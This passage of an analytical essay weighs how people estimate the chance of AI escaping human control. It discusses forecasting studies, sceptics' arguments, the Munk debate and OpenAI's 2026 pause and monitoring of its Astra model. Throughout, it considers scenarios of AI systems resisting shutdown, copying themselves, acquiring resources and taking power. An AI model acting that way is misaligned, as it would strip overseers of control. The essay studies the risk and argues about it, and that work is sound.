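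Critics of basing policy on such forecasts also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a panel's forecast of 3 percent isn't one. Restrictions often burden particular people. Limiting the release of open AI models, for example, would hurt the companies and individuals who rely on them. Officials may also not know how to interpret the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

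This is a strong objection to expensive policies, but a decision requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts. Both groups should accept a precaution with a threshold of 0.1 percent and reject one with a threshold of 25 percent. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the threshold is between the two medians.

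Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both medians may be far too high. In that case even some cheap precautions wouldn't be worth taking, and the rest would be worth taking even without the risk. They recommend such policies, which help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader reasonably asked how they could be so confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide, because leaving AI alone is also a policy and can be wrong.

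Others go further and treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to relax. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, that extinction from AI is one "distant possibility" among many, and that we should go ahead. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We would not know what it would do, and nobody would find that comforting.

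Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument, and each has a problem. The first is to say that humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions, so the base rate of extinction is about zero. But someone else could count the dozen or so times in human evolution that a more intelligent successor species replaced its predecessor, and get a base rate of about 100 percent. The second is to treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. By Alexander's account, doctors used that rule to tell people not to worry about the new coronavirus spreading between humans, and it did spread. The third is to list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1 percent chance, but a person who thinks of another hundred then halves the estimated danger without learning anything about the ship.

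Alexander says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50 percent, but the result of this rule depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets 50 percent if the only alternative is survival, but a third if survival is split into two kinds. So ignorance doesn't establish a high probability any more than a low one. Alexander reached his own estimate, 33 percent, by thinking about the arguments, and a sceptic who wants to say 0.01 percent has to do the same.

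### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

The formula has this problem too, because the threshold C / (rL) shrinks towards zero as L grows. Suppose someone counts everyone who might ever live if humanity survives, which raises the loss in the first example from 1,000 units to a million billion. The threshold for the cheap precaution falls from 0.5 percent to 1 in 200 trillion. A person who finds AI escape absurd would then have to take almost any proposed precaution, whether they put its probability at 1 in 100,000 or one in a billion. The difference between an unlikely scenario and an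 absurd one would no longer affect anyone's decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection using Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minuscule chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. They say this way of thinking strongly influences people in AI safety. They add that the stakes don't need to be infinite, because with billions of lives at risk, a 1 percent chance already seems to justify draconian measures such as halting AI development.

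The case for taking a middling probability seriously works with ordinary stakes, so it doesn't depend on solving Pascal's mugging, which has no agreed solution. Jones's main case counts only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley deliberately do the same in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They think democracies can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

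Limiting the loss this way also makes the probability matter again. If the loss L is $10 million per person, a precaution that costs each person $100 and removes a fifth of the risk is worth taking if the probability is above 1 in 20,000. Someone who puts the probability at 10 percent should accept it, and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should refuse. The second person should still be willing to pay up to $20 if the precaution would remove a fifth of the risk, but someone who finds the scenario absurd probably doesn't believe it would.

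A 1 percent risk doesn't settle whether to halt AI development, even with billions of lives at stake, because a halt would also give up any life-saving cures AI might have found.

### When the warnings keep failing

Someone who warns of every disaster that has a 10 percent chance of happening will usually be wrong. After several false alarms, listeners stop paying attention and may ignore the warning that matters. Chivers thinks this is the main reason officials and journalists keep quiet about such risks, since they have bosses to please and don't want to be known for false alarms. C should therefore include the loss of trust that warnings can cause.

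Alexander's example of someone who handled this well is the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. In 2014 she warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases within months, but there were only about 30,000. In February 2020 she told people to prepare for the coronavirus. Alexander thinks it's a mistake to score her as right half the time, because both times she was saying that the disease might become a catastrophe and that it made sense to prepare. He also suggests that warnings like hers may have helped contain Ebola, which is possible, but anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen could make the same claim.

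He returned to the problem on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), using the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it's safe, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. Suppose the patient then keeps raising the dose by 100 mg. The doctor starts out 90 percent sure that the drug becomes lethal at some dose up to 1,000 mg, with each step equally likely to be the lethal one.

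| Safe doses so far | Chance that the drug has a lethal dose up to 1,000 mg | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Suppose a doctor raises the dose of a drug step by step, warning each time that the next dose could be lethal. Each safe dose makes it a little less likely that the drug is dangerous at all. But the chance that the next dose is lethal rises, because fewer doses remain that could be the lethal one. The doctor is right to sound more worried about the tenth dose than the first, even though the first nine were safe. Warnings about increasingly capable AI systems can follow the same pattern.

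The table depends heavily on the doctor starting at 90 percent. If the doctor had started at 10 percent, the chance of the next dose being lethal would never get much above 1 percent. Past failures count heavily against a doctor who said that 100 mg would certainly kill. People who warn about AI can protect their credibility by giving a probability with each warning, so that others can check their calibration. But it would take about thirty independent false alarms to show that 10 percent was too high.

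### OpenAI's decision in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is at this level if it can do either of two things without detailed human guidance. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

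OpenAI gave no probability, but it acted on strong results in its own tests before the question was settled. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions, and planned tests with government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the White House it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

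OpenAI published few figures on the burden of its precautions, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in in July, which didn't involve Astra, so not all of these measures followed from the doubts about Astra.

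The doubts were justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, says the model does meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after adding new safety requirements. It judged Astra safe enough to release, but at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses.

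The August decision would have been just as sensible if Astra had fallen short of the threshold. A few weeks of delay and some extra computing were minor compared with the danger of a tool that can break into critical systems, so even a fairly small chance of that danger justified the decision. The outcome is also OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and it concerns an ability rather than a disaster, so it is very weak evidence about the chance of AI escaping human control.

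Anthropic's safety policy contains the best argument against pauses like this one. The company had committed to pausing training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to the policy, as quoted by Axios, the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. In that case, the pause's r in the formula would be zero or less, and no probability could justify the pause. The argument is much weaker for the OpenAI precautions that protected outsiders from its own experiments, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run Astra without monitoring.

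## Answering someone who dismisses the scenario

People who dismiss the idea of AI escaping human control rarely give a probability, so it's often unclear what they are denying. They could mean any of five things.

| What the person may mean | What they haven't told you |
|---|---|
| The probability is negligible | Very little, if they mean below 1 in 1,000 |
| It isn't what I expect | Whether the chance is 40 percent or 1 in 100,000 |
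| It's too far off | How likely it is once the technology exists |
| It isn't worth studying yet | How likely it is at all |
| I have no estimate | Whether they would accept any rough range |

Only the claim that the probability is negligible clearly contradicts an estimate of 10 percent. "Too far off" may also contradict it, depending on the date in the question. The other three objections are compatible with 10 percent, so two people can argue about them while agreeing on the risk.

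### What well-known sceptics have said

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, comes closest to claiming a negligible probability. He has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is. Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century, so LeCun's estimate is tiny if he means the comparison literally.

In a 2023 debate in Toronto, LeCun suggested that AI poses no existential risk because people will solve the problem. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this to our attitude toward everyone jumping off a cliff at once. That would cause extinction, but nobody campaigns against it because people wouldn't do it anyway. On Byrnes's reading, LeCun thinks it's easy to make an AI subservient and that engineers will obviously do so. A useful reply to LeCun therefore has to be about engineering, since telling him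 how bad extinction would be doesn't address those beliefs.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning project, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too far off to be worth studying yet, and he didn't estimate how likely it was to arise once AI was far more advanced. He said this eleven years ago, so it shouldn't be taken as his view of today's systems. According to the Talking Points Memo column, Gary Marcus also doubts the predicted dates without dismissing the risk.

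The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side in Toronto, rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future. She also argued that talking about it dangerously distracts people from present problems such as misinformation and bias. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the same complaint: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Someone could hold this view about priorities while believing the risk is 5 percent.

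*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim about distraction with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe didn't draw their attention away from those harms. The experiments measured only the public's worries, so there could still be a trade-off in how governments spend money or time.

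Sceptics' estimates can differ widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full results of the 2023 study in which people who disagreed about AI argued for eight weeks. At the start, one of the eleven sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in a billion, and another put it at 3 percent, which is 30 million times higher. One sceptic explained that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

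### Separating claims that people have merged

A person can also dismiss the scenario by saying that someone has already debunked it, which merges several claims. Rob Bensinger once untangled a similar muddle on his own side of the argument. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had written that his social circle seemed to expect him simply to accept Nate Soares's criticism of multiplying stages, when he wanted to give it some weight and no more. Bensinger replied that the circle might be confusing four claims, which were roughly these:

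1. I find Soares's case for many routes to disaster convincing, so my probability is fairly high.
2. Soares has proved that case, and no reasonable person could disagree.
3. Soares and Yudkowsky have shown that multiplying stages isn't reliable in general.
4. It's unreasonable to say that anything requires several steps, so we can assume AI disaster doesn't, without looking.

Bensinger works with Soares, but he accepted only the first and third claims. He rejected the other two and praised Sempere for resisting them, if people were in fact making those claims to Sempere.

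"AI doom has been debunked" could likewise mean several things: that the speaker finds the arguments weak, that someone has refuted them beyond reasonable dispute, that long theoretical arguments are usually wrong, or that nothing supported by such an argument deserves attention. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study distrusted long theoretical arguments, yet most of them still thought the subject deserved attention. A person can think the arguments are weak and of a kind that is usually unreliable, and still give AI doom a 3 percent chance.

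### Five questions to ask

The first question should be "Is it under 1 in 1,000, or just not what you expect?", because the answer may end the argument. Byrnes imagined asking something like it of the AI researcher Blake Richards, who was more worried about AI's present harms. If Richards said the chance of AI killing everyone within 20 years was one in a gazillion and not 10 percent, Byrnes would reply that they had found their disagreement and should discuss that. The question fails if the person has no estimate or picks a number just to get past the question, or if the options are badly chosen. At a Harvard event on AI risk in 2026, the lowest answer on the audience survey was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so someone at 4 percent and someone at zero would have had to tick the same box.

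Once there is a rough number, it helps to ask, "Which step do you reject?" *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises people argue from into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. One person may think that a system everybody chooses to obey isn't "out of control", which is a matter of definition. Another may accept the definition but doubt that pursuing goals leads an AI to seek power, which is a matter of causes. More evidence would help only the second conversation. Some people don't reject any particular step but think that too many things have to go wrong. That's a legitimate answer, and the next thing to discuss is whether those things share causes.

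One question to ask somewho dismisses a scenario is whether their objection applies to that story or to the whole class of scenarios. In the Toronto debate, Mitchell said that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were a dead end, and Byrnes agrees with her about that. But other researchers are working on causal reasoning, built-in physical intuition and learning through a body, so the objection rules out only the stories in which language models do the damage.

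"Killing everyone is hard", a favourite argument of the sceptics in the 2023 study, applies to extinction scenarios in general, not just to one story. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much depended on it by also asking about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1 percent, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32 percent. So the objection matters a fair amount, but the groups still disagreed enormously without it. Believers can abuse the distinction between one story and the whole class of scenarios by saying that every objection applies only to the story. They should be able to name an objection that would apply to the class.

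Asking "What observation would move you?" works partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is now *p* should therefore think there is at most a *p*/*q* chance that it will ever rise to *q*. If they say 1 in 100,000, the chance of ever reaching even odds can't be more than 1 in 50,000. So if they also say that an AI resisting shutdown would take them to even odds, and that they can easily see that happening in the next few years, their actual estimate must be higher than 1 in 100,000.

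The two people also have to picture the same observation. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone worried about AI may hear "an AI resists being shut down" and imagine it defying powerful governments. A sceptic may imagine something that only technically fits the wording. They will then be answering about different events.

The last question is "What do you expect instead, and how sure are you?" In the 2023 study, both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

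The sceptics therefore seem to expect people to stay in charge for centuries after machines can outthink them. They could be right, and some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would always require humans. But it's a remarkable forecast, and asking only about catastrophe would not have revealed it. Rosenberg and colleagues list the reason for the gap as a question for further research. People can also dodge this question by telling a pleasant story about the future, which is why it includes how sure they are.

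### The same lunch twice

Two invented colleagues, Nadia and Owen, are talking over lunch about AI escaping human control. Nadia says it worries her. Owen laughs and says he has seen that film. She says Geoffrey Hinton takes it seriously, and he says Yann LeCun doesn't. When she tells him he can't prove it won't happen, he replies that she can't prove aliens won't land in the car park. They go back to work, each a little more convinced that the other hasn't thought about it.

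Now suppose Nadia starts by describing a scenario in which, by the end of 2070, AI systems have taken power from nearly everyone, and people have tried and failed to take it back. She asks whether Owen thinks that's less likely than 1 in 1,000. "No, it's more likely than that, maybe one in a hundred," he says. "I just don't think it'll happen." When she asks what would stop it, he says the company running the system would notice and switch it off.

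Nadia asks whether that would also stop a slower version, in which thousands of companies and ministries hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Owen hadn't considered that version, and he raises his estimate to 2 percent. He says he'd raise it to 20 percent if a government tried for a month to shut down a system and failed, but he gives that only a 1 in 20 chance. He's about 80 percent sure that the future will be useful AI, bad regulation and some expensive accidents.

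Then he asks what would make her less worried. She says that ten years of much more capable systems with no serious attempt to evade shutdown would lower her estimate from 15 percent to about 8.

The two people end up giving the scenario probabilities of 2 percent and 15 percent. Neither expects it to happen, but their odds differ by a factor of about nine. They should both accept a precaution that is worth taking at any probability above 1 percent, though they would still disagree about one with a threshold of 10 percent.

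### "You can't rule it out" isn't 10 percent

The answer to Nadia's first attempt was fair, because "you can't rule it out" is as true of a scenario with a 1 in 100,000 chance as of one with a 10 percent chance.

A reader of Byrnes's analysis argued that sceptics have the harder job because they have to show that the chance of AGI within 20 years is essentially zero, while a 5 percent chance is enough to justify urgency. Another reader thought this came close to Pascal's mugging. The first replied that with 8 billion people alive, even a 0.0001 percent chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

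That arithmetic is correct, and it's a good reason to take small risks seriously. But the stakes don't change the probability, which is still one in a million. The 5 percent is the chance of AGI arriving within 20 years, not the chance of disaster. If AGI would then have a 10 percent chance of escaping for good, the chance of both is 0.5 percent.

The five questions work just as well on people who are worried. You can ask them whether they think the probability is above 5 percent or are only sure it isn't zero, and which steps their arguments support. In the discussion with Sempere, one commenter objected that two of Bensinger's arguments for a high risk were about software in general, so if they were enough to show that AI would probably kill everyone, they would show the same about PowerPoint. Bensinger agreed that he had been assuming more: that general intelligence is very powerful, that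 people can automate it and that it isn't friendly by default. The case for a high probability depends mostly on those assumptions, so anyone defending it has to argue for them.

Worried people should also be able to say what would reassure them. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25 percent to 2 percent if there were a theoretical solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, that most people who had thought carefully about the problem accepted. They gave that a 5 percent chance by 2030. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median participant would have lowered their estimate to 6 percent. Both are real answers, although they depend on the opinions of people the participants already trusted.

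### What eight weeks of careful argument achieved

The 2023 study is the best available test of whether careful questioning brings people's views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in its 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned participants, and the institute found others through a wider search.

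Pairs from opposite sides had a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

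| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of this movement came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4 came out. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered theirs.

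Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a survey at the end each side could describe the other's best arguments well. Byrnes says he feels very strongly that anyone who puts the risk this century below 1 percent hasn't thought about it carefully enough. That's hard to reconcile with the fact that some people spent 80 hours on the question and still ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent, though he could answer that they gave the theoretical arguments too little weight.

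The question that did the most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about one point.

A "yes" would push that pair further apart. The concerned member would go from 22.9 to 30.5 percent, while the sceptic would move only from 0.20 to 0.22 percent. A "no" would take the concerned member down to 19.4 percent, so the expected agreement comes from a few years passing without incident. Other sceptics would react more strongly to a "yes", and their median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

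For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were alignment researchers. Deferring to people whose judgement you trust is reasonable, but evidence that persuades the people one group trusts may not persuade the other group.

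The project showed that much of the dispute was about timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. One sceptic later wrote that their group broadly agreed that the risk rises substantially over longer periods.

The definition of "existential catastrophe" may also have caused part of the dispute. In this study, the term meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't have counted, so the medians aren't estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control. One reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes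 from AI in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing.

The evidence suggests that good questions can show people where they disagree without making them agree. But it comes from 22 people chosen because they disagreed, with no comparison group that argued in the usual way. Nobody has tested the five questions above as a set.

People who haven't settled on a view are much easier to persuade. At the Harvard event, Soares gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a discussion that included counterarguments and then audience questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The size of the effect is doubtful because Soares co-wrote the study and the audience had chosen to come. The result also doesn't show whether the newcomers' estimates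 became more accurate.

### The Munk debate

The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto is a good example of what happens without such questions. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who have warned about the risk, argued for it against LeCun and Mitchell. Audience support for the motion fell only from 67 percent to 64 percent, which was enough for LeCun and Mitchell to win.

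It's hard to say what those people had changed their minds about, because the motion included no probability or date. Someone who thought AI had a 2 percent chance of ending civilisation could have voted either way.

Byrnes, who puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years above 50 percent, found five ways in which LeCun and his opponents talked past each other. One was that they differed on whether to count efforts to prevent a disaster when calling something a threat. Fires rarely spread through cities because there are fire departments and building codes. You can conclude that fire isn't a threat, which is how LeCun spoke about AI, or that it's a threat we have to keep working on, which is how his opponents spoke.

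All four speakers also argued about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He criticises Bengio, who is on his own side, for nearly conceding that the risk matters only if it's less than 20 years away.

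Policy was another source of confusion, because people tend to treat "this is a big problem" as if it meant "the government should ban it". Byrnes thinks AI risk is a very big problem, but he was weakly against a ban on large training runs that others were then proposing. The remaining two sources of confusion were that Mitchell changed the subject to which problems deserve attention, and that both sides tended to choose arguments for the mood they created.

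Byrnes then suggests that the speakers could have discussed whether LeCun's technical plan for a subservient AI would work, because several of LeCun's other arguments rely on it. For example, LeCun says that good people will use their powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, which they can't do if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI obey. With Mitchell, they could have discussed whether anyone can be 99 percent sure that dangerous AI is more than 30 years away. Byrnes thinks nobody should be that sure either way.

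### When someone won't give a number

Some people will answer that they don't estimate probabilities. That can be sensible. They may not have thought about the subject much, in which case "I don't know" is more honest than "5 percent". They may worry, with some justification, that a casual guess will later be quoted as "expert puts the risk at 5 percent". And someone like Mitchell, who on Byrnes's reading wants a mathematical model checked against data, has no such model to use. But it is a mistake to refuse to estimate the chance and then talk as if it were zero.

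Other questions can draw out most of the same information. Would you be astonished if it happened by 2070, or only surprised? Is it more or less likely than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity? Has anything in the past two years made you more worried, or less? Someone who answers "surprised, less likely than the pandemic, a bit more worried" probably doesn't put the chance at 1 in 100,000, though they haven't given a figure that anyone could quote.

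It may be even better to ask about a particular precaution. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". Two people who agree on that have little need to settle the number. Someone who won't name a probability can still say whether AI companies should have to test systems for attempts to evade shutdown before releasing them. If they say no, you can ask whether that's because they think such attempts won't happen, which is a claim about probability, or because they think the tests wouldn't work or would cost too much.
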